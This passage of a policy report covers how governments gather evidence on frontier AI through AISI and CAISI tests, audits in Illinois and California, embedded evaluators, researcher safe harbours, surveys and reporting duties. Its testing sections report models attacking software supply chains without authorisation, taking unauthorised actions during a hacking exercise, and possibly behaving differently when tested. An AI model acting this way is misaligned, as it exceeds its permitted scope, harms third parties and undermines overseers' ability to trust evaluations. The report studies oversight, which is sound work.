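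Government testers such as AISI, part of the UK's science ministry, and CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, don't need developers' money, but they do need their cooperation. Hatheway notes that CAISI works through voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. CAISI also concentrates on national security, so officials will need other sources to find out, for example, whether chatbots give children bad advice. Whoever runs a test, the model may behave differently than it does in ordinary use.

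### A UK test of hacking ability

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest hacking test so far. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI simulated the network of a company doing sensitive research, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber-defence agency, helped review the network's security.

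Each model started on a computer with hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no passwords. It had to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator in the research part of the network. AISI gave the models no hints and had not planted a way in.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
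| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Some news reports gave more dramatic figures. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* says GPT-6.2 Astra needed only 5 hours 18 minutes and $50. Both figures are about a third of the median, so they probably come from one of the fastest runs. Officials should also check how many runs the models completed and why any others stopped, because the success rate leaves out runs that crash or exhaust their budget.

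AISI listed several ways the test was easier than a real attack. It had turned off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer computers. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against taking the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But a larger budget or a human helper might have improved the results, and RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026) reports that AISI considers them a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

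OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks earlier, with safeguards against riskier hacking requests, so the public could already guess that the model was good at hacking. But the public could not have learned from OpenAI how the model would do on a network someone else had designed. AISI also revealed that it had spent five months building the test and had expected it to stay difficult for some time, but the models beat it at the first attempt. Officials who rely on such tests need to know how quickly the tests can go out of date.

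OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the public version has stricter safeguards. This is a fair point about what an ordinary customer can do with the model, but it is less reassuring if someone steals the model or gets around the safeguards.

### When a developer and a government tester seem to disagree

An earlier AISI test shows more clearly why a second source helps. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. One of OpenAI's comparisons, reported in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, was a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks in which OpenAI's monitoring flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times for more serious misbehaviour.

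On 28 September, AISI reported that in its own simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people install. The Next Web reported rates of 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, with OpenAI's hacking safeguards turned off.

Both findings can be right, because OpenAI simulated everyday coding and AISI simulated hacking, and the difference doesn't show that OpenAI concealed anything. But someone who had read only OpenAI's comparison might have trusted Astra to respect limits in any kind of work. After AISI's test, a company that wanted to use Astra for security testing would have good reason to restrict what Astra could access.

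Government testers can cause incidents too. In another exercise, AISI ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks and gave them live internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unauthorised actions while looking for a way into the simulated network, and that AISI had not told the models how they were allowed to use the internet. AISI published an incident report and has since tightened its security. A law on incident reports should cover government testers as well as developers, because a model can do the same damage from either's computers.

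### Access without a legal right

AISI cannot compel a company to share a model. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request affected models OpenAI and Anthropic launched on 22 September. A senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies". AISI regained access after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

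A delay of 17 days matters a great deal when the aim is to test a model before the public can use it. A tester who depends on the developer's goodwill may also hesitate to publish something that could jeopardize its access to the next model. Nothing suggests that AISI has softened a report for this reason, but a legal right to test would remove the doubt and the risk of another interruption. The EU's AI Office already has a limited right of this kind.

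Governments don't need a developer's permission to test a model whose weights are public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test of a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, conducted shortly before the company planned to publish the weights. AISI has also found that recent open models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Tests of open models therefore give officials some idea of what closed models could do several months ago. They are a poor guide to the newest closed models, and AISI cautions that open models may not repeat closed models' more recent jumps in ability.

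### Audits in Illinois and California

Unlike testers, auditors mostly check whether a company follows its own rules, and may never run the model. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require outside audits of frontier developers. From January 2028, large developers must hire an auditor every year to check whether they have followed their published safety frameworks, so a developer with a weak framework could pass easily.

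The law includes some protection against bias. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a May version of the bill, bars developers from making the auditor's pay depend on the result. The amendment also gives auditors access to unredacted documents, but lets the developer restrict note-taking and require auditors to read the documents on its premises. These restrictions help prevent leaks, but an auditor without notes may struggle to defend a finding that the developer disputes.

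The main weakness is that the developer receives the auditor's report, removes trade secrets and other sensitive material, and publishes the rest. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. Illinois could fix this by requiring the auditor to send the complete report to the state on the same day it goes to the developer.

The law firm Cooley (2026), which advises technology companies, warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" by exposing gaps between a company's policies and its practice. Regulators would probably want the reports for that same reason. Cooley also advises companies to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers confidential. Legislators should therefore specify which audit documents a company can't withhold as privileged.

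California signed two laws on auditors in September 2026, but neither makes a developer hire one. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. These auditors may charge the companies they assess, as long as their pay doesn't depend on the result.

An early draft gave developers a strong reason to seek certification. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that if someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. Legislators dropped this presumption, and under the final law an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't settle it. The change was sensible because the presumption would have made the most lenient certifier the most attractive,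 but it also leaves developers with less reason to use the scheme.

The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 nobody may sell an audit of compliance with California's AI rules without registering with the state. Auditors must keep their evidence for ten years, and their reports must describe any important gaps in the information or access they had. Officials often need to know about these gaps first, but the law requires auditors to give the report only to the company they audited.

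Legislators also weakened a rule on auditors who go to work for their clients. An earlier draft barred an auditor from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version only stops individuals from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit. An auditor who hopes to join a developer later may be reluctant to write a harsh report about it.

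Illinois's first audits will begin a year before California's register opens, so California could learn from them. California should also budget for the work. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) records that the agency expected an earlier version of the bill to cost it $5 million to $10 million a year.

### When the audited company pays

Even with a ban on paying auditors by result, auditors have a big incentive to go easy on a company, because it can hire someone else next year. If an audit earns the auditor $1 million a year, and a critical report makes the client 50 percentage points less likely to return, the report costs the auditor $500,000 in expected income next year.

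The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year experiment there in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Factories in Gujarat had to hire and pay an outside auditor to measure their pollution. The researchers took 473 factories and moved about half of them, chosen at random, to a new system with four changes:

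- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to wrongly report that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. Auditors who worked under both systems were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from using better auditors.

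The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed. The pollutant was also easy to measure. An engineer can repeat a chimney reading in an afternoon, but two competent auditors might honestly disagree about whether an AI developer's monitoring is adequate.

Bond ratings provide some evidence from a field that depends more on judgement. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, studied a period in the 1970s when Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds but Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did. Once Standard & Poor's began charging issuers, its ratings rose to about the level of Moody's.

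Illinois and California let the company choose its auditor. A stronger law could require every large developer to pay into a state fund and have the state choose each auditor at random from an approved list. A different auditor could then repeat part of one audit in ten. At first, there may be too few qualified auditors for random assignment, particularly since developers will want them to meet strict security standards. In that case, a state could at least limit how many years in a row a developer can use the same auditor, and require the developer to explain publicly why it replaced one early.

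### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company instead of receiving a finished model shortly before launch. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting them, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

An evaluator who is present throughout a project could solve problems that other forms of testing can't. They can see models that the company uses internally but never releases. They can also learn how many tests the staff ran, including any not reported in the system card, which helps them judge how much to trust a clean result.

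The pledges are voluntary, though, and their value depends on the details. An official should ask:

- Who chooses the evaluators, and can the company remove them?
- Which models, logs and meetings can they see?
- Can they publish or warn the government without the company's approval?
- Who pays them, and may they later take a job at the company?

People who share an office for years may also become reluctant to criticise each other. To reduce this risk, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission itself employs the resident inspectors at nuclear plants and limits how long each one stays at the same plant. A government agency or an independent body could hire and rotate AI evaluators in the same way.

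### Safe harbour for outside researchers

Independent researchers can investigate questions that neither developers nor governments have thought of, but doing so may break a developer's rules. To find out whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice to teenagers, for instance, a researcher might pretend to be 14 and ask the same question in 200 ways. The developer's software could wrongly flag this as misuse and close the account.

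A full safe harbour would protect researchers from bans as well as lawsuits. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reviewed seven companies' policies in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta already offered some legal protection, mainly to people looking for conventional security flaws. But Anthropic and Meta kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so researchers whose results embarrassed either company could not count on this protection.

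Some companies also run programmes that give researchers access, but the companies choose who gets in. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or another independent body could approve researchers in advance, and that companies should give reasons for suspending an account and allow appeals.

In the United States, government policy gives independent researchers only partial legal protection. Since 2022, federal prosecutors have had a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers with computer crimes. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it is unclear whether a test for racial bias counts as security research. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for research into bias and other harmful outputs from AI models, partly because it thought much of the researchers' difficulty came from companies' terms of service rather than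 copyright law.

A legislature could require large developers to offer both protections. To prevent abuse, the law could exclude anyone who steals data or harms real users, and give the developer a short period to fix a dangerous flaw before the researcher publishes it. Researchers would still have only the access a customer has, so they couldn't test the model without its safeguards or see how other people use it.

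### Asking businesses how they use AI

Laboratory tests can't measure how many businesses use AI or what they use it for. Each developer knows about its own customers but not about the whole economy. A government can get this information through official surveys if it asks the right question.

The US Census Bureau surveys a sample of about 1.2 million businesses, part of it every two weeks. It originally asked whether a business had used AI in producing goods or services. In late 2025 it broadened the question to cover any business function. A bakery that used a chatbot to write its advertisements could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

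About 10% of businesses said yes to the old question about AI use, and about 18% said yes to the new one. Most of the jump came from the wording, but a chart combining both figures would show AI use almost doubling in a few months. Officials should compare only answers to the same question. When an agency changes a question, it can give each version to a random half of the sample for a few rounds to measure how much of the change in answers the wording caused.

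Private surveys can produce very different figures. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 88% of respondents said their organisations regularly used AI. McKinsey's respondents included many people from large companies around the world, while the Census Bureau counts every American business equally, and most of those are small. Because firms differ so much in size, it also matters whether a survey counts firms or workers. If 99 firms with ten employees each don't use AI and one firm with 5,000 employees does, 1% of firms use it, but that firm employs 83% of the workers.

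These figures don't measure whether AI did good or harm. A business that tried a chatbot once counts the same as one that replaced half its customer-service staff. A statistical agency could ask a smaller group of firms which tasks they use AI for, whether they have stopped using it for anything, and why.

Surveys of the public can also reveal harms that people don't report. Crime surveys already do this by asking a random sample of people about crimes against them, including those they didn't report to the police. Suppose the police receive 5,000 reports of AI-assisted scams in a year, and a survey suggests that 50,000 people were victims. The reporting rate is then about one in ten, and officials can use it to correct other counts of the same kind of scam. Surveys work less well for very rare harms, and for scams that victims never noticed or didn't know involved AI.

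### Counting lost jobs

In March 2025, New York State tried to measure AI's effect on jobs by adding a question to the notice that employers must file before large layoffs. Employers are asked to tick a box if technology or automation was a cause. Journalists reported in early 2026 that no employer had ticked it, although companies such as Amazon and Goldman Sachs had filed notices.

The recruitment firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, by contrast, counted about 55,000 layoffs across the United States in 2025 that employers had publicly attributed to AI. Neither figure is reliable, because a company may be reluctant to tell a state government that it replaced people with software but happy to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient.

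In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off or hired because of AI, how many they were retraining, and how many jobs they had left unfilled. Counting unfilled jobs is a good idea because a company can stop hiring graduates without having to file a layoff notice.

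But the bill still relies on employers to say what caused each change, and often they won't know. If a bank cuts 500 jobs after a fall in profits and buys new AI software in the same month, it could honestly give either reason. It would be better to collect facts that an auditor could check, such as the number of employees in each occupation and the date the company introduced a particular tool. Statisticians could then compare employers that adopted AI with similar ones that did not, though this can still mislead if the adopters were already growing faster or slower than the others.

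### Data that platforms and developers hold

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to say, so researchers also need companies' own records. Since October 2025, the EU's Digital Services Act has let researchers who study risks such as harm to children or to elections apply for non-public data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

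A national regulator decides whether researchers qualify for access to a platform's data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. The regulator then orders the platform to provide the data. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, for example if the request would expose trade secrets, but the regulator decides whether to grant them. This gives platforms much less control than Meta had over the Facebook election experiments.

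The Act also lets researchers collect data that is already public. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing this kind of research. But researchers can request only data that a platform has, and they must know enough about its systems to describe what they want. A public list of each platform's main datasets would help.

The Act was not written for AI developers. It applies to a chatbot only if the Commission designates the service as a very large platform or search engine, and it doesn't cover models that businesses use in their own software. Legislators could create a similar right for researchers to study records of how people use AI models. Conversations with chatbots can be very private, so researchers might have to work on secure computers and take away only totals.

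For now, outsiders mostly rely on usage data that developers choose to publish. In September 2025, OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* found that about 4% of messages were about computer programming. That month, Anthropic reported that about 36% of conversations with Claude involved computer and mathematical tasks, mostly coding. The two companies have different customers and used different categories, so neither figure describes AI use in general.

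The data that developers exclude can matter even more. OpenAI's study covered only personal accounts, and left out banned accounts and people who said they were under 18. Privacy is a good reason to leave out children, but a reader can't use the study to learn how children use ChatGPT or how often people misuse it, which are two of the things a regulator would most want to know.

A statistical agency could make such data more useful by asking every large developer to fill in the same table each quarter. The table could list users by age group and country, the share of use that comes through other companies' products, and the number of accounts banned for each kind of misuse. The agency would define the categories and publish the totals. It could also check a random sample of each developer's classifications, because developers often use their own AI models to make them.

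## Checking whether a reporting rule works

The growing number of reports received under a reporting duty shows only that companies are filing something, though a government can easily mistake it for success. Officials can apply four tests to find out whether the duty works.

| Test | How to check | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Are the reports complete? | Compare them with a list that the companies didn't compile | Outsiders keep finding events that nobody reported; almost every reported result is good |
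| Are they true? | Compare them with measurements, logs and filings elsewhere | Figures repeat from year to year, or improve just after a change of method; two authorities get different numbers |
| Does anyone use them? | Ask staff which reports they read and what they asked next | A backlog builds up; nobody asks follow-up questions; the agency learns of incidents from the press |
| Did a decision change? | Write down the planned decision before reading the report, then compare | Reports arrive after the decision; officials can't name one that mattered |

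A rule can pass some of these tests and fail others. Acting on a false report can do more damage than failing to read a true one.

### Complete files and incomplete journals

Clinical trials are the best-measured case. To sell a new drug in the United States, a company must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its main trials, including the failures. Researchers can therefore compare the FDA's files with what doctors read in journals. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) made this comparison for 74 trials of 12 drugs.

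| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published accurately | Published as positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published trial would have seen 48 apparent successes out of 51, or 94%. In fact, 38 of all 74 trials succeeded, or 51%. The drugs also looked 32% more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing papers or journals had rejected them.

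A missing paper is easier to spot than a misleading one. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, which covers these trials and 31 newer ones, describes how ten trials with negative results were published as positive. The papers left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the trial's main outcome with a secondary one. A completeness check should therefore confirm both that the company filed a report and that the report includes the measure the company had named in advance.

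Antidepressants may be an unusually bad case. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* found that four of 24 trials were unpublished and that antipsychotics looked only slightly better in the journals than in the FDA's files.

Reporting on antidepressants has also improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the study with 30 trials of four newer drugs. Journals accurately reported seven of the 15 negative trials, or 47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs. The 11% would be four of the 36 older trials, but the 2008 paper counted three. Journal articles exaggerated the newer drugs' effect about half as much as the older drugs'.

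In 2005, journals began requiring researchers to register trials, and a 2007 law made companies report results publicly, so the new rules may partly explain the improvement. All five failed trials of one newer drug, vilazodone, stayed unpublished, and the 2022 paper lists no registry number for any of them. But the newer trials were also about three times as large, and large trials are harder to leave unpublished.

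### Why the heart trials are only suggestive

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, found a larger change. They examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

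Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones. Registration makes researchers name their main outcome, so they can't measure ten outcomes and then present whichever improved as the purpose of the trial. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a benefit on a heart-related measure other than their main outcome. If researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, they might have claimed success in nearly half of these trials, not far from the earlier 57%. Kaplan and Irvin also ruled out another explanation, that later trials compared new drugs with better treatments, because about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods.

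However, the registered trials were also the later ones, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new drug to help. The institute had also become more involved in running its trials. According to the paper's start dates, 18 of the 25 later trials began before the public registry opened in 2000, so registration can't have shaped their original plans. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the drop. A comparison of registered and unregistered trials from the same years would be more convincing.

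### Results that never arrive

In 2026 the FDA estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the reporting law still had no results on the public registry, although results are generally due a year after a trial ends. On 30 March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Some recipients may have submitted results that were still going through quality control, and some of the trials were publicly funded, so not all the missing results are due to companies hiding bad news.

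The FDA can fine offenders up to $10,000 a day, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*. But McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* reports that the agency has sent 232 preliminary notices and eight formal ones since 2013, and has never imposed a fine. Companies report much more fully when they need the FDA's approval to sell a drug.

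The FDA can calculate the missing share only because researchers register trials before they know the results. Nobody can do the same for AI safety tests without a list of the tests that developers planned. A law could require developers to register each major test, with its main measure, before they run it. They could register a test confidentially if publishing the entry would reveal an unreleased product.

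### Pollution cuts on paper

The US Toxics Release Inventory provides evidence about whether reports are true. Congress created it in 1986, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories that handle large amounts of listed chemicals must report their releases every year, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures.

Companies reacted quickly to the US Toxics Release Inventory. In 1988 Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90% within about four years, and the share prices of heavy polluters fell when the first figures came out in 1989. Reported releases fell by almost half over the following decade. The inventory set no limit on pollution, so much of its influence came from managers, investors and neighbours seeing the numbers. But other environmental laws became stricter in the same period, so disclosure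 was not the only cause of the decline.

Some of the reported reductions may not have happened. Factories can estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a company can lower its reported total by changing its method. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared factories' reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors. When factories reported large reductions, the monitors did not always show similar ones.

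They also checked the first digits of the reported figures. In many sets of real measurements, about 30% of the numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% start with 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. Invented or roughly guessed numbers often don't fit it. Later work with this method was more reassuring. For example, *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) found that factories' figures for lead had become more accurate. The method needs many numbers, so it would be little use on filings from a handful of AI developers.

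Errors can also make a company look worse than it is. The EPA's data showed dangerous emissions in Portland, but a reporter ProPublica sent to investigate found that the problem did not exist. An official who checks only reassuring reports would miss a mistake like this.

The EPA looks for warning signs and contacts factories whose reports seem odd. Its checks, which EPA's *TRI Data Quality* lists, have close equivalents for AI:

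| What makes the EPA suspicious | Possible equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| The same quantities in several parts of the form for more than two years | The same wording or scores in reports on different models |
| Figures that differ from those the factory gave another EPA programme | Different incident counts for California, the EU and investors |
| Large stocks of chemicals that evaporate easily, but small releases to air | Millions of agent runs with internet access, but no incidents |
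| A report that nobody certified | A safety summary that no executive signed |

None of these proves that a report is false. A developer that reports no incidents may have excellent safeguards, but the agency should ask how it looked for incidents.

### Estimating how many incidents are missing

Incident reports have no equivalent of the FDA's files, but officials can estimate how many incidents went unreported by comparing two incomplete lists of incidents. Ecologists use this method to estimate fish populations. They mark the fish from one catch, release them, and check what share of a second catch is marked.

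In this invented example, companies report 30 incidents in a year. An independent group, working from victims' accounts and network records, lists 40. Twelve incidents appear on both lists. Companies therefore reported 12 of the 40 incidents that the group found, or 30%. If they reported 30% of all incidents, the total is:

30 × 40 ÷ 12 = 100

The two lists together contain 58 different incidents (30 + 40 − 12), so about 42 are on neither.

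This assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that companies are no more likely to report an incident the group found than one it missed. In practice, a dramatic attack on a well-known company will probably appear on both lists, while a false form sent to a small charity may appear on neither. The overlap is then larger than it would be if the lists were independent, which makes the estimate too low.

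Suppose that eight of the 12 shared incidents were prominent. An official can estimate the prominent and ordinary incidents separately:

| | Reported by companies | Found by the group | On both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent | 10 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Ordinary | 20 | 32 | 4 | 160 |
| Both kinds | 30 | 40 | 12 | 170 |

The same reports now give an estimate of 170 incidents instead of 100. The opposite error, an estimate that is too high, can occur if companies mostly report what happens on their own computers and the group mostly finds attacks on outsiders, because the overlap will then be too small.

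Officials should also check how the group built its list. If it copied cases from developers' announcements, those cases will automatically appear on both lists. An official who failed to notice that four pairs of entries described the same events would find eight matches instead of 12 and estimate 150 incidents. Even if everything else is right, 12 matches are so few that chance alone leaves a range of roughly 65 to 130 by one common method. The method also can't count incidents that could never reach either list, such as those in logs that nobody has searched.

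### Whether anyone acts on the reports

Staff can show that they use reports by keeping a short log of who read each one, what the readers asked and what they did next. A report that doesn't change policy can still be useful if different findings would have changed it. The log should also include decisions made outside government, because a reporting rule may influence those too. For example, OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own records.

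Good evidence can also have no effect because the people who gather it don't make the decision. In 2026 the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, seems to have tested the technology days beforehand, but its results had little influence. The decision resulted from a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Nobody in the federal government is legally required to listen to the centre. A law could at least require whoever makes such a decision to explain in writing how they used the test results.

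### How reporting rules defeat themselves

Penalties can discourage companies from looking for problems. Suppose a law fines developers $1 million for each incident, and outsiders discover one in ten of the incidents that a developer doesn't look for. A developer that searches its logs and reports an incident pays $1 million. One that never searches pays an average of $100,000 per incident, which is $900,000 less.

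Agencies can also receive more reports than they can handle. California's Bureau of Investigations, which looks for crimes behind serious workplace accidents, says it can investigate only some of the 2,300 to 2,800 cases it is responsible for each year. National Law Review's *Understanding California AB 2321, Part 3* predicts that this will continue even though the state is adding 14 posts. From January 2027, the bureau will also receive reports of "serious exposures", which the new law doesn't define. A vague definition of an AI incident could overwhelm a much smaller office.

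Secrecy can keep a finding from people who need it. The FDA knew about the failed antidepressant trials, but doctors, who relied on the journals, often did not. In California, developers file summaries on internal use of their models with an emergency office. The summaries stay out of public records, so another agency might not know to ask for them. Under the state's workplace-safety law, by contrast, the safety agency must immediately pass reports of serious accidents to investigators and prosecutors, and set up a routine or automated way of sending them to the bureau, according to National Law Review's *Understanding California AB 2321, Part 1*. Sharing reports this way reduces secrecy but gives the bureau more to read.

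### Too few people to read the reports

An agency without technical staff can collect reports but can't tell a thorough safety test from a weak one. The EU has the broadest powers over frontier developers but few people to use them. Its unit for the most capable models has about 35 staff according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, or about 40 according to a *New York Times* report that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Dagens PS says the work will probably need more than 150 people.

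The AI Office has about 145 employees, but many don't work on enforcement. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 people in the office's two enforcement units, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes 38 people as additional staff, but they may be the same people as the existing unit, which is about that size.

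Recruitment has been slow. The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* adds that staff must be EU citizens and that officials feel pressure to balance nationalities. AI companies also pay much more. The office can get technical help from a panel of 60 independent experts without adding permanent posts, but its staff still have to ask the right questions.

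The American centre has less money and less security than the British institute. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the centre has received $10 million a year for three years. A bill in Congress would double this, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. The British institute has almost six times the American centre's funding according to Transformer, or about eight times according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

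The centre has problems besides money. Transformer says the centre has some of the best technical staff in Washington, but that the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments in June. In November ABC News reported that the centre had no permanent head and that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this arrangement could lead to altered or muted findings, while supporters think it could bring the centre more attention and funding. The arrangement doesn't show that anyone has altered a result, but outsiders can't check if the centre publishes nothing.

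### Making the rule work

Spot checks are the best protection against false reports. The EPA concentrates its checks on factories with the largest releases, the highest risk scores and the biggest changes from the year before. An AI regulator could do the same, but it should also pick some reports at random, because a developer that knows the triggers can stay just below them. If the regulator checks a random one in five reports, a developer that files a false report every quarter has a 59% chance of being checked at least once within a year (1 − 0.8⁴). Each check has to compare the report with the developer's logs, because rereading the report would reveal little.

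A rule that penalizes false statements also needs to penalize silence. Mondaq notes that for some AI systems, the EU can send a simple request that a company may ignore, but can fine the company if it replies with something incorrect or misleading, so a cautious lawyer would advise saying nothing. The EU's binding requests avoid this problem because companies also face fines for failing to respond, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The FDA's experience suggests that a modest automatic charge for late reports may work better than a large fine that nobody imposes.

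Developers that report promptly should pay much smaller fines than those that don't report. In the example of the $1 million fine, a developer gains by searching only if the fine for a self-reported incident is below $100,000, and lower still once the cost of searching is included. Alternatively, the law could set a $20 million fine for incidents that outsiders find first, so that not searching would cost a developer $2 million on average. The discount should apply only to the fine, so that victims can still claim compensation and the regulator can still order repairs.

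At least once a year, the agency should publish a summary of how many reports it received, how many were late, how many it checked and corrected, and which decisions the reports informed. Other agencies that deal with the same risks should get the full reports automatically and have the same duty to protect trade secrets.

Finally, the law should set a date for reviewing the duty, perhaps two years after it starts, and specify what the review will measure. Developers should supply comparable records for the year before the duty begins, so that reviewers have a baseline. A before-and-after comparison would still have the same weakness as the heart trials, because AI models will have changed too. Reviewers could get better evidence by introducing a new question at different times for different developers. Legislators can drop questions that nobody has used, and tighten the duty if the two-list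 estimate suggests that most incidents are missing. Someone outside the agency should carry out the review, because the agency has an interest in the result.
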